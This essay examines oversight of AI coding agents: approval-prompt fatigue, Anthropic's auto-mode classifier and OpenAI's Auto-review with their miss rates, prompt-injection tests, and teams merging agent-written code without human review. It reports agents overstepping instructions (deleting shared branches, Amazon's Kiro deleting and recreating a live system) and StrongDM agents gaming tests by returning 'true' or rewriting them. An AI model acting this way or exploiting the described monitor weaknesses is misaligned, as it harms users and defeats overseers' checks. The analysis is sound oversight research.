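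*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the user saw a prompt that gave too little information (some cases involved both). Prompts typically show the command but not its effect. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it approves everything in the script. These reports cannot show how often bypassing approval prompts leads to harm, because they leave out sessions in which no damage occurred.

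### What a high approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that developers approved 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts. The company's August announcement puts the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic takes these figures as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they have to approve many mostly harmless actions.

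Approval rates alone don't show whether a reviewer is tired or is attentive and has little to reject. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 percent. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which is not subject to fatigue, approves about 99 percent of the requests it examines. The rise from 93 to 97 percent is also ambiguous, because better models may have proposed fewer bad commands.

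Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Part of the gap is probably due to plans giving users more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) rates a bare command on a single line among the least informative things an agent can show, and plans and side-by-side views of file changes among the most informative. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design, so although the 39 percent rate shows that users read plans, it doesn't show how many dangerous commands they approve.

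Fatigue may not be the only cause of repeated approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that they may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. Reducing fatigue would therefore not be a complete remedy if deadlines are also a cause, because a rested developer with a deadline still has a reason to click "yes". *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which examined the related task of reviewing agents' finished code, found that the approval rate of 400 repeat reviewers rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience.

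*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors, which measures attention more directly. Anthropic planted such errors in 2026 to compare people with a replacement it was already selling.

### How auto mode decides

The replacement is auto mode, which Anthropic released as a preview in March 2026. In this mode, Claude Code can read a project's files without a check because reading changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project, since version control keeps the earlier versions and the developer can undo a bad edit. Narrow allow-rules, which approve specific actions in advance, still apply, but auto mode suspends any that are broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs.

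Next, the agent tries to delete a batch of branches from the company's shared server. A second model, called a classifier, either blocks the action or lets it run. The classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter allows an action, the action runs immediately. If the filter flags it, the second stage reviews the same material, reasoning step by step, and may allow the action after all. In this example the classifier should still block the deletion, because the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Anthropic adapted the case from its log of real incidents.

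When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return, so someone must be present to answer them. In an unattended run, the March version ended the process at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still does not run. Repeated blocks therefore no longer stop an unattended run that may be going wrong.

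Anthropic's figures from March show what the second stage gained and what it cost.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

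At the fast filter's rate of wrong blocks, a session would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 harmless actions, and the developer would have to answer prompts again. At the full system's lower rate, reaching the limit would take about 5,000. But the full system missed about nine of the 52 dangerous actions, while the fast filter alone missed three or four. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to.

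Anthropic could have kept the stricter filter, but users had already responded to interruptions by bypassing permissions. A filter that stopped them every few minutes might have led them to do so again, leaving nothing to catch a harmful action. With the second stage, Anthropic therefore accepted less protection in each session in the hope that more sessions would have some. It acknowledged this tradeoff in March, calling auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permissions, arguably a step back for people who review every action carefully, and no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

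Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so at least some of the old prompts had worked.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

For the study it published in August, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

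The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Using both checks would therefore have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. If human and machine errors were unrelated, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught six, so the commands that were hard for the classifier were probably hard for people too. Because of this shared weakness, which Sagan warned about in backups, a tired human adds very little to a good filter.

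Asking people for approval less often would help, but perhaps not enough. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human attention as a limited resource and finds that asking about more actions can make a system less safe. In a rough calculation based on the testers' results, a developer who answers 200 prompts, catching 17 percent of the dangerous commands among the first 50 and 5 percent of the rest, catches about 8 percent overall. If a filter passed on only 20 of the 200, including nine-tenths of the dangerous ones, and the developer still caught 17 percent of those, the overall catch would rise to about 15 percent, nearly double but still low. The calculation assumes that the number of prompts caused the decline. Anthropic does not report whether it placed the dangerous command at random, and testers who reached 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest from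 the start.

The testers also had less reason to read what they approved than developers on their own machines do. The code was not theirs, the environment was artificial, and an approval could not destroy a week of their work. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them and had no deadline, which may have made them more careful. It is hard to say which effect is larger. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch about 41 percent, less than half the classifier's rate.

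The classifier's 89 percent figure applies only to commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. Real mistakes are often ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed 81 percent of the actions that went beyond the user's request. The tests used an early version, in April, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

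An independent trial suggests that people can do much better than 13.6 percent under other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a trial in which people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaching actions.

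The comparison is loose because the participants, tasks and kinds of bad action differed. But Yan's trial made bad actions easier to spot. It had only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were bad. Anthropic's study had a single bad command, written as code, among many harmless ones. The 13.6 percent therefore measures how people perform with prompts of that kind and is weak evidence about human judgment in general.

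Yan's results also suggest that fewer prompts alone do not restore attention. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven bad ones, to the participant. These participants still approved 46 percent of the bad actions, slightly more than the people who decided on everything. A third group wrote standing rules for categories such as spending money and deleting things, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when a prompt appeared, and they approved two-thirds of the bad actions they saw. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a check works.

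### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in real use under manual approval and auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded each session for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

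These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and that could change the result. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 in manual mode and 300 in auto mode, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and contain more actions. The same percentages would mean about six seriously harmful sessions under manual approval and seven under auto mode. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates, so nobody outside the company can tell whether something like this happened.

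Users also choose their mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches from auto mode to manual approval when a session touches live infrastructure. A mistake there is more likely to count as serious than one in a scratch file. If many users do the same, manual sessions will look worse even if manual approval is the better check. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the experiment with planted commands is stronger evidence because it tested both checks on the same commands.

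### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. It relies more heavily on a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can edit certain files and run commands but cannot reach the network. The sandbox enforces these limits without judging the agent's intent. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent weighs what the user asked for against the likely damage.

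Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. In manual mode, Codex would have stopped to ask a person about each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Across OpenAI's internal use, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with auto-review than in manual mode.

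In tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review refused 90.3 percent of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions, for example by weakening security settings or deleting data irreversibly. It refused 99.3 percent of actions that resulted from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Auto-review's 9.7 percent miss rate for oversteps cannot be compared directly with the 17 percent for Anthropic's auto mode, because OpenAI tested on synthetic cases and Anthropic on real ones. Anthropic's system missed far fewer synthetic data leaks than real oversteps.

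Anthropic commissioned the only direct comparison of its auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review, which tested resistance to prompt injection. The testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each setup. None succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's models with permissions bypassed, so most of their resistance came from the models themselves. Auto-review made a larger difference, reducing the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 percent to 5.83 percent. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

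Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers found cases in which Auto-review approved actions it should have refused, and that the company does not expect such systems to offer guarantees. Auto-review examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so it cannot catch harm done inside it. It also does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its aims, and OpenAI relies on other monitoring for that.

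### The incentives behind the new defaults

Each prompt interrupts the developer immediately, whereas a dangerous command is rare and may never come. A developer who approves everything or turns the prompts off saves time almost every day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit when its output is approved. Prompts in coding agents go against this recommendation by design, because the person answering them is usually the one who wants the task finished. An automatic reviewer has no deadline, but the company that sells it benefits when customers are interrupted less.

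Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, though the most productive teams may also have been the first to adopt it. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting the next morning. Customers who pay by usage also spend more when their agents run longer, so Anthropic would have had a commercial reason to remove the prompts even if they had worked well.

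Bypassing a check is free, so charging for the check gives users a reason to skip it. Auto mode's classifier uses extra tokens, the units of text by which AI companies meter usage, and Anthropic at first counted these toward customers' usage. On 7 August it stopped charging for them on its individual and Team plans. Anthropic's release notes record that on 19 September a version without the charge became the default for large businesses and for customers who pay by usage. Some of these customers still pay when their setup cannot use that version. Customers who no longer pay have one less reason to skip the check, though it still adds a short delay.

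Business customers also had longer to prepare. Auto mode became the default for individual and Team plans on 14 August, but Anthropic left it optional for larger organizations so that their administrators could review the change. It became the default for interactive sessions on every plan about six weeks later, on 28 September. Individuals who don't study release notes probably need the time at least as much, but an organization has more to lose and an administrator who can object. Anthropic staff told the software developer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company also uses auto mode.

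As of late November 2026, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Manual mode is still the default for unattended runs and for organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data. Anthropic moved some unattended runs to auto mode on 29 September and moved them back on 16 October. In manual mode, an unattended run has nobody present to approve an action, or to click through the prompt without reading it, so the action doesn't happen unless the operator has allowed it in advance.

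Some developers have kept human approval for a few kinds of action. The engineer at Nuro switches back to manual mode when Claude Code comments on colleagues' work, and a manager at the health technology company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so they may be more careful than most. Their approach produces few prompts, and the stakes of each are obvious, so developers should find each prompt easier to take seriously. But developers have to remember to switch to manual mode for risky work, perhaps late on the day of a release. Engineers at Nuro also use deny-rules, which block actions such as deleting a folder and its contents. These rules apply in every mode, including the one that bypasses permissions, so a developer in a hurry cannot disable them by changing modes or clicking "yes".

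## Merging agent-written code without human review

A developer who no longer approves each of an agent's commands can still reject the finished code. Agents usually deliver this code as a pull request, and many companies require a second engineer to review it before anyone merges it into the shared code. Agents can now produce pull requests faster than engineers can read them. In response, a team at OpenAI made human review optional, and a team at the security company StrongDM banned it.

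### What review does besides finding defects

Suppose an engineer at the online shop opens a pull request on Monday that changes how refunds work, and a colleague approves it on Tuesday without finding a fault. The review was still useful. The overnight wait gave the engineer time to remember that some customers pay with gift cards. Two people can now explain the refund code, so if it fails while one is on holiday, the other can repair it. Both are also named on the change, which gives each a reason to be careful, though Sagan would add that each may rely on the other to catch mistakes.

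Skipping review is riskier when an agent writes the code, because there may then be nobody at the company who understands it, whereas a human author would. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that existing legal frameworks rest on the assumption that somebody looked at the work, and that engineers who stop reading code will lose the knowledge they need to diagnose a failure. The company then has neither an independent check on the software nor people who can repair it by hand.

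### Why a few more changes can swamp a reviewer

Suppose one engineer at the shop reviews code full time and can handle 10 changes a day on average. Changes arrive at random, and some take much longer to review than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from opening a pull request to finishing its review is 1/(10 − *a*) days, where *a* is the average number of changes that arrive each day.

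| Changes arriving per day | Average time to finish review | Average number of open changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

Going from 8 changes a day to 9.5 adds 19 percent more work but quadruples the wait. The reviewer cannot use a quiet morning to review changes that arrive in the afternoon, so the queue stays short only if the reviewer has time to spare. At 8 changes a day, a fifth of the reviewer's time is free, and a manager might mistake this slack for waste. Above 10 changes a day, which is the most the reviewer can handle, the backlog grows without limit. At 12 a day, it grows by two changes a day and reaches about 40 after 20 working days.

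The shop then has four choices. It can hire a second reviewer, and if each takes six of the 12 changes, the average time falls to a quarter of a day. It can have the agents submit fewer changes and lose some of the output it wanted. It can shorten each review by a third, which raises the reviewer's capacity to 15 changes a day and cuts the average time to a third of a day. Or it can stop requiring review before merging. Neither of the last two choices adds expense or reduces output at first, and shorter reviews still leave an approval in the log.

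Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses records from 22,000 developers to compare each team's periods of lowest and highest AI use. Merged pull requests per developer rose by only 16 percent, but the average time in review tripled. In the model, a 16 percent rise from 8 changes a day also nearly triples the average time. The match is partly luck, because the starting load of 8 is invented and the real pull requests also became 51 percent larger. If the time needed to review a change grew in proportion to its size, the shop's reviewer could handle only 6.6 changes a day, fewer than the original 8.

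### OpenAI's experiment with optional review

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small OpenAI team let Codex write every line of a new product, including its tests. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo, who led the work, estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

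Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, responds to their comments, and repeats this until they approve it. People may review a pull request, but the team does not require it. Few checks can block a merge, and the team often reruns flaky tests later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo's justification is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can attend to. He adds that this would be irresponsible in a team with low output.

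The motive for skipping human review is much clearer here than in the Knight Capital case. According to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), the team began producing code faster than it could review it when a third engineer joined. Each engineer produced about 3.5 pull requests a day, so three produced about 10.5, slightly more than the team's full-time reviewer could handle.

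The team also made its reviewing agents more lenient. In Latent Space's interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo explains that the agent writing the code at first acted on every review comment, so some changes never settled. The team told the reviewing agents to favor merging and leave out minor issues, and let the writing agent postpone or reject feedback. Most human review now takes place after the merge, when Lopopolo reads a sample of the code to see where the agents need help.

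Whether skipping review saves money depends on how much more a fault costs to fix after the merge. As a rough example, suppose one change in 20 contains a fault and a reviewer would catch half of the faults. Reviewing 40 changes then stops one fault. If each review costs $50 in time and delay, stopping that fault costs $2,000, so review is worthwhile only if fixing the fault after the merge would cost at least $2,000 more than fixing it before. An agent might fix a fault in an internal tool for a few dollars, while one in a payment system might cost far more.

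Rare disasters can make a team's observed average cost misleading. Suppose one fault in 1,000 costs $5 million and the others cost almost nothing. The true average is then about $5,000 per fault, so review is worth its price. But a team that merged 1,500 changes would have introduced only about 75 faults, probably none of them the expensive kind, so its experience would suggest that corrections are cheap.

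The argument for skipping review before a merge therefore depends on three conditions, which the experiment largely met.

| Condition | Why it matters | OpenAI's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Quick detection | A fault can do harm until somebody notices it | Mostly met: Codex can run the app and read its logs, and hundreds of staff use it, but gradual decay in the design is harder to notice |
| Reversible changes | A correction is cheap only if it also undoes the damage | Mostly met: merged code does not go live automatically, so the team can often fix it before a release |
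| Limited harm | Somebody bears the damage done before the correction | Met: the users were OpenAI staff and outside testers, and the app had no strict reliability targets |

The team kept a human check later in the process. Lopopolo told Latent Space that a person still starts each release and must approve a brief test of the app before the team distributes it. This check takes far less time than reading every pull request, but it can catch only faults that show up in brief use, so it would probably miss a security hole or slow data corruption.

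Corrections also took more of people's time than the slogan suggests. At first, the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up poor code. They later wrote their standards into automatic checks and had agents propose the clean-ups. A person can review most of these in under a minute.

Skipping review also left the engineers with less shared knowledge of the code, because reviewers used to pick up some of it as they read. A colleague once replaced the tool that Codex used to operate the app, and Lopopolo kept working without knowing anything had changed. The team now meets for 45 minutes every day, largely to tell each other what is in the code. For seven engineers, that comes to about 26 working hours a week.

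Tessl reports that output had reached 70 pull requests per engineer per week by June 2026. This was probably about a fourfold increase, since Lopopolo's own post gives the starting rate as 3.5 a day, and he told Latent Space that the rate had risen to between five and ten a day in early 2026. Tessl gives the starting rate as 3.5 a week, which would make the increase twentyfold. At 70 a week, a team of seven produces 98 changes per working day, and reading them all would take almost ten reviewers working at the shop's pace.

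Lopopolo acknowledges that the approach depends on the repository's structure and tools, and that nobody yet knows how well such a codebase's design holds up over years. The team also started from scratch, so it had no old code with forgotten dependencies. He gives no count of faults that reached users, or of faults that human reviewers used to catch, so the experiment shows that pressure on human attention removed a check, but not how effective that check had been.

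### StrongDM's ban on review

StrongDM went further than OpenAI in removing human review, but it also spent heavily on checks to replace it. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes a three-person team, formed in July 2025, whose rules forbid people to write or review code. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) notes that the team was building software to manage users' permissions across several services, the last kind of product he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed code.

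Such software could easily fail all three conditions that OpenAI's experiment largely met. An employee who gains access to too many files has little reason to complain, so the fault may go unnoticed for months. The company cannot undo a leak of confidential data, and the harm could be very large.

Ordinary tests did not give StrongDM enough protection. Its agents found that a program that just answers "true" can pass a narrowly written test, and an agent that can edit the tests can rewrite them to match faulty code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, descriptions of what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. For example, a scenario might have a new employee ask for the finance folder, which they should get only after a manager agrees. A model judges each run, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy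 the user.

The team runs these scenarios against its own copies of Slack, Google Drive and four other services that its software works with. The copies let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. According to Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, agents built the copies largely from the services' public documentation.

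McCarthy points out that engineers could always have built such copies, but they cost so much that no one proposed it. Agents made them affordable. So cheap agent labor, which can overwhelm existing checks, can also add new ones if the company spends some of the savings on them.

StrongDM spent heavily on tokens. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer, or about $20,000 a month by Willison's estimate. That would pay for another engineer in most places, so the ban on human review probably saved more time than money.

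Stanford Law School objects to the replacement checks because the same class of technology writes the code and judges it, so the agent and the judge may miss the same fault. A human tester is useful partly because people make different mistakes. Hidden scenarios stop an agent from writing code to fit the test, but they don't help if the judge shares the agent's misunderstanding.

An average score can also hide serious failures. If 9,990 of 10,000 runs satisfy the user, satisfaction is 99.9 percent, whether the other ten showed a date wrongly or let an intern read the payroll. For permission software, the team would need a separate rule that blocks a release if even one run allows unauthorized access.

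The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March 2026, soon after StrongDM published its rules (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Two weeks later, Delinea and Yubico, a maker of hardware security keys, announced a product to add human approval to "AI Software Factories" (Yubico, 2026). It requires a person to sign with a physical key before a high-risk step, such as releasing code to customers. The companies offered early access from the second quarter of 2026.

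The product is for Delinea's customers, and the announcement does not mention whether StrongDM's own developers still work without human review. It does suggest that the new owner expects customers to want a person's name attached to a release. The key helps establish responsibility by proving that someone was present and approved the step, but that person may not have understood the code, so this approval could also become a formality.

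### Why OpenAI's code reviewer lets some faults pass

Companies that want to keep a check before the merge can use an agent as the reviewer. OpenAI offers one, which by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. It also reviews every pull request inside the company. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain why they deliberately traded some recall (the share of real faults that the reviewer reports) for precision (the share of its reports that are correct). They argue that developers bypass a check that is slow or raises too many false alarms, as many users of coding agents did with approval prompts.

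The designers want to show a developer only reports whose expected benefit is positive. They calculate it as follows:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the report − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a real fault saves an hour, checking a report takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes through distraction and lost trust. A report with a 50 percent chance of being correct then saves 10 minutes on average. A report with a 30 percent chance loses six minutes, and the break-even point is 37.5 percent. A reviewer tuned to that threshold leaves out every report below it, including some that would have identified real faults.

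The break-even point depends heavily on how much damage the fault would do. If the fault would waste ten hours, the report is worth showing at a probability of about 5 percent. A company that doesn't also count harm to customers, only its developers' time, will leave out too many reports of faults that would mainly hurt customers.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer comments on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself in the cloud. Authors change the code after 46 percent of these comments, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written code. OpenAI takes the small difference as a sign that the reviewer has not become much weaker at judging its own model's code.

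However, these figures cover only the faults that the reviewer reported. Codex and its reviewer are the same model with different tasks, and a fault that both miss produces no comment to accept or reject. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on known faults, but people or earlier reviewers had already found those. Trębacz and colleagues say that merged changes now need fewer bug fixes, but they give no numbers. They also warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

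### Whether unreviewed changes cause more failures

Industry data show that more code is reaching users without review and that many companies are having more failures. Nearly all of these data come from companies that sell software tools, and the data don't establish that the lack of review caused the failures.

Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, found that merges with no review by either a person or an agent were 31.3 percent higher when teams used AI most. This is a relative increase, and Faros does not give the starting share. If 10 percent of changes had skipped review before, for example, about 13 percent would now. Agents opened fewer than 1 percent of the pull requests on their own, so the data mostly describe developers who use AI and submit the result themselves.

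The 242.7 percent rise in incidents per pull request that Faros reports is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9 percent and merges per developer by 16.2 percent, so with a constant number of developers, incidents per merge should have risen by only about 36 percent. Faros may have drawn the figures from different groups of companies, since some metrics needed data from only six. It also describes incidents per pull request as the probability that a merge causes an incident, although incidents can have other causes, such as a failed server.

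In newer figures from Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), unreviewed merges rose by 76.3 percent, far more than in the earlier data, but incidents per pull request rose by only 14.5 percent. If missing reviews were the main cause of incidents, incidents per pull request would probably have risen more. Better models or tests may have made up for the missing reviews, or teams may mostly skip review for harmless changes. Monthly incidents still rose by 125.4 percent because teams merged many more changes.

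New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) surveyed 200 US technology managers and executives. Of these, 94 percent rated AI-generated code higher than human-written code at review, but 78 percent reported more production incidents over the past year. Sixty-two percent said their teams often or always ship AI code without checking it line by line, though that code may still have had a lighter review. New Relic sells tools for monitoring software in use, and all the respondents had a say in buying software. The survey asked about the number of incidents, which can rise simply because a company releases more code.

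A survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools, produced similar results. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81 percent of the 300 engineering leaders surveyed at large US and British companies had experienced an incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The leaders estimated that 35 percent of AI-generated code reaches production before their engineers fully understand it. But a large company can easily have one incident in six months, and without a figure for human-written code it is hard to say whether AI made things worse. The companies all build complex, mission-critical software, where faults are particularly hard to find.

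DORA, a Google research program on software delivery, has the largest surveys. In 2024, according to TechTarget, a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 percent fall in delivery speed and a 7.2 percent fall in delivery stability. The 2025 survey had nearly 5,000 respondents (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told theCUBE Research that more AI use was now associated with faster delivery, "but instability persists". DORA changed its measures between the two years, so the effect sizes cannot be compared. Google also sells AI coding tools, which makes its finding about instability more credible than its finding about speed.

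DORA concludes that AI amplifies what a team already does well or badly, and repeats this in its May 2026 report on returns from AI. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) lists strong reviews among the practices that teams need first. Faros disputes DORA's conclusion because it found that quality fell as much in well-run organizations as in others. It argues that its own records show what happened, while surveys show how developers feel. Records are better evidence of incidents, but Faros sells access to its records.

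None of these sources connects a particular unreviewed change to a later failure. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, makes this point about Faros and New Relic. To do so, a company would have to trace each incident to the change that caused it, record whether anybody had reviewed that change, and compare unreviewed changes with reviewed ones of similar size and risk. Without that comparison, skipping review would look safe if teams did it only for spelling corrections and dangerous if they did it in emergencies. A company could also merge a random selection of low-risk changes without review, which would show more directly what review had been catching.

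That amount may be smaller than defenders of review assume. Faros ran an AI reviewer on 28 merged pull requests that its engineers had approved, and reports critical findings in every one. Either the engineers had missed serious faults, or the AI reviewer raised false alarms of the kind OpenAI tried to avoid.

### Small, frequent releases as an alternative

Many engineers prefer small releases that they can undo quickly to a long review. If an online shop releases a 20-line change by itself and checkout fails five minutes later, the engineers know what to reverse. If they hold 50 changes for a week of review and release them together, any of the 50 could be the cause, and two changes that are harmless separately may cause the failure in combination. A delay meant to provide slack can therefore make a failure larger and harder to diagnose.

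Some evidence supports this view. According to Sev's (2026) summary in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, DORA's 2025 research found that small batches and reliable rollbacks protect teams against instability. paddo cites Stripe, which released changes to its payment software 5,978 times in a year, or about 16 times a day. Automatic checks rolled back 1,100 of these releases, and the service was still available more than 99.999 percent of the time. Stripe did not say how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

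These methods often keep a delay but move it to after the merge. The hosting company Vercel, for example, sends a new version to 5, 10, 25 and then 50 percent of users, with six hours at each stage. Most users wait a day for the change, and a fault that shows up early reaches only a few users. The wait no longer takes up a reviewer's time, but faults that take longer to appear still get through.

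The volume of agent-written changes makes staged rollouts harder. A team that produces 98 changes a day, as seven OpenAI engineers would at the June rate, and sends each one through a day of stages would have about 98 rollouts under way at once. An alarm would again have dozens of possible causes, and users would be running many combinations of versions that nobody had tested together. Combining changes into fewer releases would make each release larger, and shortening the stages would leave less time for slow faults to appear.

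Agents have not kept changes small either. In the first Faros data, pull requests grew by 51 percent while releases per week fell by almost 12 percent. Together with the rise in merges, this implies that each release contains about twice as much changed code, though only a tenth of the data includes releases. Companies could limit the size of pull requests. Agents can follow such a limit more easily than people can, because splitting up the work takes an agent little effort.

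Merging more changes also adds work for the engineers who respond to incidents. If 1 percent of changes cause an incident, a team that merges 10 a day has one incident every two working weeks, and a team that merges 100 a day has one every day. These engineers then face a backlog, as the reviewers did. In the newer figures from Faros, the average time to fix an incident rose by 25.8 percent.

Companies can add capacity to keep up. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, and the company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and capacity to undo releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). There are also signs of wider improvement in the more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026 covered by *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026).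 The success rate of tests on the main shared code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing that code sooner. But most teams were not delivering software any faster, because unfinished work was piling up before the merge. The publisher of these figures also sells the service that runs the tests.

No release method helps much with a change that nobody can undo. paddo lists deleted database columns, sent emails and payments among the changes that need a plan before release. Such changes are a small enough share of most teams' work that an engineer could read each one. A company could require human review for them and let agents merge the rest, provided it classifies changes by what they can do. A size limit alone would not be enough, because a single line can delete a table of customer records.

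## Amazon's outages and the return of two-person review

Amazon was adding human review while OpenAI and StrongDM were dropping it. The change followed failures in its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in December 2025 and on its shopping site in March 2026. The Financial Times, CNBC and Business Insider described these failures using internal documents and unnamed employees, and Amazon disputes several of their claims. No official account exists like the SEC's order on Knight Capital, so outsiders have to compare the leaks with Amazon's replies.

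### The Cost Explorer outage of December 2025

Four people told the Financial Times that in mid-December AWS engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a customer-facing system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, databases and settings that the service runs on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report and includes Amazon's reply.

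Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to clear an obscure fault from a test copy that nobody is using, but on a live system it leaves customers without service until the rebuild finishes. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, identifies the tool involved as CloudFormation, which can create or remove a whole set of cloud resources from one written description, so a single instruction can delete everything a service depends on.

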